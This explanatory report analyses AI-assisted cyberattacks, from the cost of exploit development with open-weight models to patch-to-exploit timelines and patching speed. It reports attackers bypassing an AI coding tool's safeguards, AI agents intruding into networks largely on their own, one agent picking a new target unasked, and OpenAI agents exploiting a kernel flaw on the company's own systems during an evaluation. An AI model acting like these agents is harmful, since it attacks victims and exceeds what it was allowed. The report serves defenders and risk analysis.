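The imitation was imperfect, because Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or more than $16,000 for each of six versions. That total included a realistic test environment and preliminary experiments. A real beginner would have to do this preparation too, or get it from someone who had. The same setup then worked repeatedly for little extra money, so one skilled person could prepare it once and sell it to many unskilled ones. Booz Allen similarly warns that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model together with its tools.

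The attack on Chrome failed despite costing about another $100,000. XBOW had broken Chrome for $40,000, with a stronger model and experts in charge. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the experts, but it suggests that money and a free model aren't yet enough for the hardest targets.

An attacker doesn't need to own expensive hardware either, since companies rent out access to GLM-5.3. Those companies could still block suspicious customers, but none intervened during Epoch AI's experiments.

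### Could cheap models already do this in April?

On 30 April 2026, more than three months before GLM-5.3 came out, the Australian Signals Directorate stated that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's "vulnerability discovery techniques" with inexpensive open-weight models. The agency didn't say that these models had found the same flaws, and it didn't name the research.

It may have been referring to the two studies covered in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which concluded that small open models could reproduce most of the vulnerability analyses Anthropic had published. In one of them, AISLE isolated the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had described and showed it to the models, according to the method quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11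 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

The researchers had therefore done a large part of the original task by pointing the models at the right code. A defender of the result could reply that an attacker can show a cheap model every piece of code in turn. The Linux kernel has over 30 million lines, or about 300 million tokens at roughly ten tokens per line, so reading all of it would cost about $33 at that price.

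After the scan, the attacker still has to separate real flaws from false reports. If the attacker divides the kernel into 300,000 pieces of 100 lines and the model wrongly flags 5% of them, there will be 15,000 false reports. A specialist who spent an hour on each would need more than seven years to check them. The quoted results don't include a false alarm rate, so the real burden could be lighter or heavier. A model that can write an exploit can do much of the checking itself, but a small model's success at detecting a flaw in selected code is not evidence that it can do that.

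Pointing a model at the right code is much more realistic when a patch is public, because the patch shows which code to examine. AISLE's result is therefore relevant to real attackers exploiting n-days, although they would still have to turn a detected flaw into an exploit. For zero-days, this evidence doesn't support the Australian statement if it is read to mean that cheap models could search as well as Mythos Preview.

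GLM-5.3 has since made the statement more accurate, though it is far more capable than the small models AISLE tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, in addition to the one revealed by a fix. The agency warned more broadly that defenders can no longer assume attackers will be many months behind. The measured gap is still about half a year, so planning for no gap is cautious, but planning for a two-year gap is a mistake.

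### The attackers who gain most

AI helps established criminal groups and smaller state-backed teams most. They already know how to break in, avoid notice and profit from access, but until now they couldn't write or afford good exploits. Elite government teams could already get the exploits they needed, though AI makes them faster. Complete beginners can now do things they couldn't do a year ago, at least with a strong model and a prepared setup, but most still can't stay hidden in a defended network or collect a ransom safely.

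## What have real attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI to carry out large parts of real intrusions since at least September 2025, mostly with stolen passwords and flaws that were already public. In two reported cases, AI also appears to have found a zero-day for them, though neither flaw was in the Linux kernel. Google described one, a login flaw, in May 2026, and Amazon described the other, a flaw in medical imaging software, in November.

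### Intrusions with passwords and known flaws

In September 2025 the China-aligned group GTG-1002 bypassed the safeguards of a commercial AI coding tool and used it against nearly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025), the tool attempted the intrusions largely by itself, and several succeeded.

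AI has also let less skilled attackers operate at scale, according to Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security. Moses describes a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

By the summer of 2026, some attackers were leaving AI agents to work unattended. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes an agent that was exploring the ministry's network in July. The attacker's server also held exploits for several known flaws and scripts containing stolen passwords. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents of this kind, including one in Taiwan in which the attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The attackers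 commonly got in through weak passwords and badly configured logins. Tenable sells a product that looks for these problems, but other companies' accounts agree with Tenable's.

AI often helps attackers mainly by making them faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign, all in less than six hours. Agents also get stuck. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an operation in which an agent failed against its first target, chose another without being asked and then couldn't pass login checks, after which the attacker went back to working by hand.

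### A criminal zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals were working together and planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems make after a password.

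Google told the program's developer about the flaw, and the developer issued a fix. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack, and it reports no victims. Errors in the criminals' work probably hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), so the exploit may have worked less well than that headline suggests. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) why the criminals wanted a single mass attack. Extortion reveals the break-in to the victim, so criminals find it hard to keep using a zero-day for long and do best to use it quickly.

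Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Most of its published evidence concerns the style of the script, which was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus and textbook formatting. The script also contained an invented CVSS score, which is especially telling because a secret flaw has no official score and a criminal has no obvious reason to make one up.

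This is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. If a criminal had found it by hand and asked a model to write the exploit, the script would probably look much the same. Google also argues that this is the kind of flaw models are good at finding. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the login rule, and it didn't cause a crash that older automated tools would have detected. But people find logic flaws too. High confidence that AI wrote the exploit therefore seems justified, but high confidence that it found the flaw seems somewhat too strong, unless Google has evidence it hasn't published.

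Google doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini model, and it doesn't name another. SiliconANGLE called this the first "confirmed" case, which is stronger than Google's wording.

### Exploits for patched flaws

In September 2026 Google said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but two months later it reported one. Investigators found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The program used several AI models to identify flaws in popular web applications from their patches, write exploits and launch them, without requiring human approval.

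There is strong evidence that the system existed and launched attacks without human input, but much weaker evidence of how many of those attacks succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, but the data may not have come from the AI's exploits, because the server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that some AI-written exploits failed and that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

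Google hasn't publicly tied exploit_agent to a known group. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. A settings file contained a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys there and "not in the chat". An AI assistant may well have written the comment for a Russian-speaking user, but the comment doesn't establish the operator's nationality, let alone a link to a government.

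Attackers may also have used AI in a larger campaign this autumn, which hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The campaign came four days after the flaws became public. According to Riley, the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used AI to write their exploits. Attackers had already exploited the same flaws as zero-days in late August, but no public evidence connects AI with those earlier, separate attacks.

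Google expects that targeting patched flaws will be a more efficient use of AI for attackers than looking for zero-days, because the patch limits how much code the model has to examine.

### A zero-day at a university

The best evidence that attackers' own AI has found a zero-day comes from a campaign against universities in East Asia in September 2026. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's control panel for Cairn, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, on the open internet without a password. The panel contained the operator's instructions and a history of the agents' actions, so Amazon didn't have to infer the AI's role from the style of the code. According to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026), the operator gave the agents a list of addresses and told them to gain access, and the agents chose their own methods.

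The agents failed for nearly a full day. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and included trying to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that the agents had collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers.

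The agents then found a flaw in MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans. About 11 minutes after they began examining how the program handled requests, they could write files to the university's server. The flaw is now in the KEV catalog, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. The 11 minutes in that headline don't include the day of failures. The agents gained root access, and with it control of the server, only in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

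MONAI Label was a much easier target than the Linux kernel. It didn't check where uploaded files would be saved, and by default it didn't ask users to log in. The agents didn't need a kernel exploit to become root because the program evidently already had root permissions, which it wouldn't have on a better-run server.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. Someone else may have known about it privately, but there was apparently no public account for the agents to copy. Amazon has only moderate confidence in the link to China, which it bases on instructions in Simplified Chinese, the server's time zone and the choice of targets. Amazon didn't identify a known group or establish that a government was involved.

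Greig reports that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university. According to The Hacker News, however, Amazon believes this happened but hasn't confirmed it. The operator did more of the work there, giving the agents a route into the university's network and telling them to attack other machines on it.

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks using Cairn, according to Zorz. The others include Gambit Security, which found a financially motivated group using it against online retailers. Attackers have also used a similar tool, Artex, against banks and other financial companies in South Korea and Japan.

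### How can anyone tell that AI was involved?

Investigators have better evidence when they can see the AI at work than when they have only its output. Amazon had the agents' history, and Google had the exploit_agent program. In the May case, Google had only a script, which it judged by its style. The criminals could have removed most of the published evidence in a few minutes by deleting the explanatory notes and the invented score.

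An October case was harder to judge. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an intruder had reached password hashes (scrambled passwords) and login secrets at a European government body within two hours. It suspected an AI agent partly because the intruder's commands labelled their output in a way that suits machine reading, but human programmers also label output so that scripts can read it. Unit 42 had also linked the break-in to a pair of new flaws called PHP2Shell but later withdrew that claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Investigators can therefore be wrong about which flaw an intruder used, and it is even harder to establish how the intruder obtained the exploit.

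The table compares the main cases. Its last column covers the evidence for AI's role, which is separate from the evidence for who was behind the attack.

| Date | Attacker | What the AI did | Outcome | Evidence for AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GTG-1002, China-aligned | Attempted intrusions largely by itself | Nearly 30 targets, several breached | Strong; widely accepted |
| Reported May 2026 | Unnamed criminals | Wrote a zero-day exploit; probably helped find the flaw | No known victims | Strong for the writing, moderate for the discovery |
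| July 2026 | Unnamed | Explored a Thai ministry's network | Full extent not known | Strong; researchers saw the attacker's server |
| August–September 2026 (PaperCut) | Unnamed | Believed to have written exploits for public flaws | Hundreds of organisations hit | Moderate; GreyNoise's assessment |
| September 2026 | China-linked (moderate confidence) | Found and exploited a zero-day | Root on one university server; a second breach suspected | Strong; history of the agents' actions |
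| October 2026 | Unnamed | Suspected of running commands after the break-in | Login secrets exposed at a European government body | Weak; format of the commands |
| Reported November 2026 | Unnamed; Russian comment | Wrote and launched exploits for patched flaws | Stolen data on the server; number of victims undisclosed | Strong for the launches, weak for their success |

### No known kernel case

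No public report appears to link an attack to a Linux kernel flaw that the attackers discovered with AI. Researchers and companies made the publicly known AI-assisted kernel discoveries, such as GhostLock. Attackers have exploited Copy Fail, but a researcher found it and the known attacks came after its disclosure.

*OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents used a public Linux kernel flaw on the company's systems during an evaluation, without a human attacker. CISA then added the flaw to the KEV catalog. An analyst who uses the number of kernel flaws in the catalog to measure criminal activity would therefore need to check why each one was added.

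### Do attackers not need them, or do defenders not see them?

OpenAI produced working exploits for hundreds of kernel flaws in a single run, yet no attacker is known to have built a kernel exploit with AI. Attackers may have little use for such exploits while easier methods work, or they may have them without defenders being able to tell.

There is good evidence that easier methods still work. In Matthews's Newsweek article, Hultquist said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that intruders in the second half of 2025 succeeded against unpatched applications and loose firewall rules. An intruder who needs a kernel exploit may not need a new one, because public exploits for flaws such as Copy Fail work on any machine that lacks the fix.

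Cost probably doesn't hold attackers back. Matthews reports that some criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. At OpenAI's October average of $1,280 per exploit, that would pay for almost 80 kernel exploits, although the thieves would need a comparable model and a system to run it.

The evidence that defenders miss AI-made exploits is more indirect. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, the university campaign and the attack on the Thai ministry because the attackers left servers exposed. If one attacker in twenty makes that mistake, which is only a guess, three such discoveries would imply about 60 operations. Whatever the true rate, careful attackers must be underrepresented in the public record. Hultquist told SiliconANGLE in May that for each zero-day Google can trace to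 AI, "there are probably many more out there". He gave no estimate, and Google sells security services, but the reasoning is sound.

AI companies can see some of what careful attackers do with the companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Google didn't connect this work to any particular attack. Nobody has a similar view of attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Amazon has another way to observe attackers, using decoy servers. According to Moses, between early October and early November these servers captured requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' working memory from real campaigns.

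Investigators could see the attackers' methods directly on the three exposed servers, which allows a rough test of the two explanations. If AI-made zero-days were common but hidden, some should have turned up there. One did, at the university, but only after old flaws and guessed passwords had failed. The operator of exploit_agent concentrated on patched flaws, and the Thai server held exploits for known ones. This fits the view that attackers try easy methods first, but it also suggests that their agents will look for new flaws when those methods fail.

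None of the published accounts of the three servers describes a new kernel exploit, but three servers are a very small sample. Even if a quarter of attackers who use AI had such exploits, the chance of finding none on three servers would be about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Attackers who leave their servers open to the internet are also unlikely to be typical of those most able to build a kernel exploit.

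The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out only in August. In the RAND data, a quarter of zero-day exploits became public within a year and a half of the flaw's discovery. At a steady rate, about 6% would become public within four months. AI may have shortened the time that exploits stay secret, but most zero-days that attackers found in August could still be secret in December.

For ordinary criminals, lack of need is the better explanation. They attack many victims and reveal themselves when they demand money, so defenders would probably have noticed if new kernel exploits were common among them. Espionage groups pick their targets, try to stay hidden for years and have more reason to save a good exploit for a system they can't break into any other way. If such a group had used AI to find a kernel flaw this autumn, the public record probably wouldn't show it.

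## How long is it from a patch to an attack?

Attackers known to have used AI have mostly targeted flaws that already had a fix. Defenders can prevent those attacks by installing the fix in time, so they need to know how quickly to do it. The best-known measure, time to exploit, has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. This measure is too narrow to show that patching has become pointless.

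### How an average can be negative

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, defines time to exploit as the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw before or after its patch comes out, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A flaw counts as plus 10 if the first known attack comes ten days after the patch, and minus 10 if it comes ten days before. Mandiant leaves flaws in unsupported products out of its zero-day count, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), a post by matthewnichols on Google's security forum. Such products may never get a patch, so there would be no date to count from.

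The average time from a patch to an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 44 by early 2021, 32 in 2022 and five in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts it at minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, Kutscher takes the negative figures to mean that exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists.

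Attacks before a patch were already common in 2018 and 2019. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from those years for Mandiant and found that attackers had exploited 58% of them before a patch was available. The average time from patch to attack was still well above zero, because a few very late attacks can outweigh many early ones.

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They hit six of them 20 days before the patch, three of them 10 days after it, and the last one 700 days after it. The average is 61 days after the patch. If they hit the last one after 30 days instead, the average falls to 6 days before the patch. The median is 20 days before the patch in both cases. An average can therefore fall by more than two months without most attacks coming any sooner.

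Some of the real delays were much longer than 700 days. Metrick and colleagues mention flaws from 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. A single nine-year delay would add about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws, though Mandiant may have excluded such extreme cases from its published figure.

### What the average leaves out

Time to exploit covers only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 CVEs published in the first half of the year. Even among 2023 flaws with a public exploit or proof of concept, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security. There is therefore a good chance that nobody will ever exploit a new kernel CVE, and an analyst who reads about one can't assume that attackers have already had it for a week.

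The average is also a poor guide to kernel flaws because it covers all kinds of software. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all in business servers that face the internet. It's also unclear which date counts as the patch date for an open-source kernel. The first reports of attacks on Copy Fail came about a month after the fix entered the main kernel source, but before a patch was available to anyone whose distribution hadn't yet packaged the fix.

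Mandiant also changed how it chose the flaws. The sample for 2018 and 2019 included old flaws if attackers first exploited them in those years. The sample for 2023 contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published the results in October 2024, so the sample could not include first attacks that came more than about 22 months after disclosure. This change may explain part of the fall from 63 days to five. Late first attacks are still common. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 148 of 495 newly exploited flaws (30%) had been public for more than a year.

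The average can also fall because investigators get better at spotting early attacks, even if attackers are no faster. Mandiant uses the date of the first reported attack, and Metrick and colleagues point out that earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* mentions better detection as a possible explanation for the 2023 figures, but adds that Mandiant has data suggesting that attackers deliberately move faster to get ahead of patching cycles.

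How quickly developers release patches also affects the measured time from patch to attack. In the 2018–19 data, a patch came out nine days after disclosure on average, but one Windows flaw was public for five months before Microsoft fixed it. An attack on the day after disclosure would count as about minus 8 days in an average case and about minus 150 days in the Windows case.

### Other ways of counting

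VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counts the time to exploitation from the day a flaw's CVE is published, because defenders often first hear of the flaw then. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that, of the 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, attackers had exploited 28.96% on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23.43% (116 of 495).

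Garrity notes that this share differs from the share of zero-days, because a fix can come out before the CVE does. Copy Fail's fix came out three weeks before its CVE. The drop still counts against the view that AI has already made instant attacks much more common, because it came in the same half-year as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication also held steady at roughly 200, compared with 196 and 194 in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

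VulnCheck did find that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both results can be true, because attackers could be exploiting the slower half of the flaws sooner without exploiting more flaws on the first day.

The security company Rapid7 measures how long a flaw takes to enter the KEV catalog. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* puts the average for 2025 at almost six times the median, which again shows how much a few slow cases raise the average. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* measures the time from public disclosure to the first observed attack and reports much larger figures than Mandiant.

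| Measure | From | To | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, average | Patch | First known attack | 63 days (2018–19) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, median | Publication | KEV catalog entry | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |
| Rapid7, average | Publication | KEV catalog entry | 61.0 days (2024) | 28.5 days (2025) |
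| TechRadar, average | Public disclosure | First observed attack | 745 days (about five years earlier) | 44 days |

All five measures fell, so the downward trend is probably real. But the later figures range from -7 to 80 days, and none of them means much unless the reader knows what it measures.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. AI can't have caused the drop up to 2023, since even in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a complete exploit without help. AI probably caused little of the remaining 12-day drop either. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

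Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a rise in zero-days doesn't explain those 12 days well.

As early as 2018, attackers exploited two flaws within hours of the patch. In the 2018–19 sample, attackers first exploited about 28% of the n-days within a week of the patch and about 64% within a month (calculated from percentages that Metrick and colleagues give for all 60 flaws). The figures for 2023 were 29% and 56%, according to CPO Magazine. The samples are small, at about 25 and 41 n-days, but they don't show that attacks in the first month became more common. Long delays did become less common. In earlier years attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of the flaws, while in 2023 they took that long for only two n-days.

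The case for an AI effect is stronger in 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into attacks rather than to a flood of new zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

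But attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so the number of exploited flaws could rise without attackers working faster. VulnCheck, which tracks a much larger set of exploited flaws, found only a 10% increase over the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. AI has probably begun to speed up attacks on patched flaws, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

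Two flaws from 2023 suggest that AI should shorten the time from patch to attack most when a flaw is hard to exploit. A flaw in a payment plugin for WordPress shops was simple to exploit, and attackers used it soon after an exploit became public. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software got immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it. According to Help Net Security, they had to get past several memory defences and a complicated custom routine. AI can do little to speed up attacks that were already easy. Most of the delay for difficult flaws came from skilled work, and the strongest models can now do much of it.

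### Why a fix helps attackers

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see where the flaw was, and often what kind of flaw it was. This is why Google expects attackers to get more out of AI by studying patches than by looking for zero-days. The exploit_agent system that Riley described worked from patches in this way.

Outsiders usually see a fix to closed-source software such as Windows only when the company ships the finished update. Users can start installing it that same day, while attackers have to compare the old and new compiled programs, which is harder than reading source code. These advantages don't protect closed software completely. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned in May that anyone who thinks AI can't reverse engineer such software is "in for a surprise", according to Vaughan-Nichols.

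Open-source developers work in public, so attackers can read a fix before most users can install it. A kernel fix appears in the main source before the distributions have packaged it, as happened with Copy Fail, and it usually comes with a note explaining the change. In the Patch-to-PoC test, an AI system triggered fewer flaws when these notes were hidden. Once a fix is packaged, administrators usually have to restart the machine to apply it, which they may put off for weeks on a busy server. Google (2023) found a similar delay on Android phones, where fixes took so long to reach users that patched flaws worked like zero-days.

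The kernel's developers used to rely on fixes being hard to recognise. Torvalds said at a conference in May 2026 that they would quietly tell the distributions to upgrade without describing the vulnerability, and that usually nobody worked out what had happened. This was reasonable when an outsider had to pick out one security fix among many ordinary ones. But in a recent case, the developers fixed a bug and "within three hours, there was a blog post" about what the fix implied.

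The three-hour figure comes from a single case and is the time to a public explanation, not to an attack. Torvalds also partly blamed security researchers' love of attention. Still, an attacker could have read the same fix just as quickly and published nothing. If AI can cheaply check every kernel change for signs of a security problem, developers can no longer count on a quiet fix going unnoticed until distributions have packaged it.

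### How fast defenders install fixes

The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach report by Verizon, a US telecoms company, found that organisations were fixing software flaws more slowly. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations had 50% more of these flaws to fix, Information Security Buzz reports.

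Attackers are known to use these flaws, so defenders should be treating them as urgent. The median of 43 days also makes organisations look faster at fixing them than they are. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so the median must cover only those. If it covered all the flaws, half would have been fixed by day 43.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a less gloomy picture of individual machines. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, counting each flaw on each system as a separate case. 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the KEV catalog, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or some 47 million, seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Among the cases that defenders closed, the median time from detection to repair was only nine days, if that median was calculated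 the same way as Verizon's.

The two sets of figures probably differ because an organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 servers has closed 99% of its cases without fully fixing the flaw. Both are useful, because the share of open cases better indicates how many machines a mass attack could hit, while an intruder targeting that particular organisation may need only one of its ten unpatched servers.

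Organisations closed more cases linked to KEV flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the total number of cases had risen from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. They fixed 63.7 million cases before the flaw entered the catalog, 30% more than in 2024, though this was a smaller share of the total (12.1%, down from 16.6%). Abbasi concludes that defenders can't catch up by hiring more people and buying more tools, and that they need automated repair. The workload did grow, but Qualys has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products for automated repair.

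### What faster patching can achieve

Exposure falls slowly at Verizon's pace. In a simple model where the share of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, the share still exposed *t* days after the patch is 2^(−*t*/43). That is 98% after one day, 95% after three days and 62% after thirty days.

Real patching is more uneven than this curve. Some organisations install fixes automatically on the first night, others wait for a monthly maintenance date, and some machines never get the fix. The model also applies a median for whole organisations to individual machines, which makes it overestimate exposure if Qualys's records are typical. It predicts that 64% of machines are still exposed after 28 days, whereas Qualys found 35% of cases open. Qualys counts from the KEV listing, which may come well after the patch, so the true gap could be smaller. A halving time of about 18.5 days would match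 Qualys's figure. The last column of the table shows a much faster, hypothetical pace.

| Days since the patch | Halving every 43 days | Halving every 18.5 days | Halving every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| 7 | 89% | 77% | 20% |
| 30 | 62% | 32% | 0.1% |

Verizon's and Qualys's figures differ widely after a month but hardly at all after a day. If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit in a day or two, nearly all machines are still vulnerable at either patching pace. If attackers need a week, only a fifth of machines are still unpatched at the fastest pace, so patching quickly can greatly reduce the damage from n-days.

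Faster patching cannot prevent the first attacks on zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, 97 were zero-days. Attackers first exploited the other 41 after a patch was available, taking more than a day for about 36 of them, more than a week for about 29 and more than a month for about 18. An organisation that installed every patch within three days would have been ahead of the first attack on between 29 and 36 of the 138 flaws, or 21% to 26%. With a thirty-day schedule, it would have been ahead on about 13%. CISA now requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to CyberScoop, but even perfect compliance would not prevent most first attacks if the 2023 pattern still holds.

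More attacks usually follow the first, however. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security. Faster patching can stop the later groups.

Suppose attacks begin seven days before the patch is released, the latest average from Mandiant, and continue until every machine is patched. If the share of unpatched machines halves every 43 days after the release, the average machine is exposed for another 62 days (43 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), or 69 in total. If it halves every three days, the total is about 11. Faster patching removes most of the exposure in this example, but it can't shorten the first seven days because there is no patch to install yet.

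## Can flaws be fixed as fast as AI finds them?

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the work that follows. Defenders can't install a patch until developers write one, and developers have so far fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI has found. By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and could confirm fixes for 629, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

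### From a report to a protected machine

A maintainer who receives a report first has to check that the flaw is real, that it affects security and that nobody has reported it before. AI makes this easier when the report includes a working demonstration that the maintainer can run, but harder when it produces many plausible but wrong reports. In Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme behind the kernel run, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding before it goes to a maintainer, because OpenAI acknowledges that even the strongest models raise many false alarms.

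To fix a kernel flaw, somebody writes a fix, which AI can draft, and other developers review it. Once the fix is in the main kernel source, developers copy it into the older versions that many distributions use. Each distribution then tests and packages it. Finally, an administrator has to install the package and usually restart the machine. AI may help to adapt and test fixes for older versions, but organisations such as hospitals and banks still decide when to restart their servers.

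Agreeing on who learns of a flaw, and when, can also take longer than finding it. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI then spent two months working with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare on the response, which included protections that would be ready before the flaw became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from this experience, in which maintainers decide who learns first. AI does little to resolve the tradeoff they face, which is that everyone they tell might leak the flaw, as happened with Dirty Frag, but anyone they leave out is unprotected on the day it becomes public.

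Unlike the earlier steps, installation takes about the same work however many flaws there are. In autumn 2026, a single kernel advisory from Debian, a major Linux distribution, covered 1,313 flaws. Developers had to deal with each flaw separately, but an administrator could remove them all by installing the update and restarting once. However, nobody can read 1,313 descriptions to decide how urgent an update is.

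### The kernel's growing workload

The kernel's security team receives five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years ago, according to TechSpot (2026). That is roughly a twentyfold increase. In May, Torvalds called the team's private mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

The number of repairs has risen as well. A chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman shows that kernel versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each. The number first passed 1,000 with version 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and was approaching 2,000 by 1 September, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026).

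The chart records repairs, because kernel CVEs are normally issued after a fix, though TechSpot describes the CVEs as flaws that researchers "spotted". Developers now fix about four times as many possible security flaws per version as they used to, but the chart doesn't show how many reports are still waiting for a fix. TechSpot also says that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent versions, and that the vast majority of the CVEs are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

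The chart is a little surprising, because in May, after version 7.0 was released, Kroah-Hartman had seen no real increase in bug fixes. Developers may have been fixing about as many bugs as before while recognising more of them as security problems.

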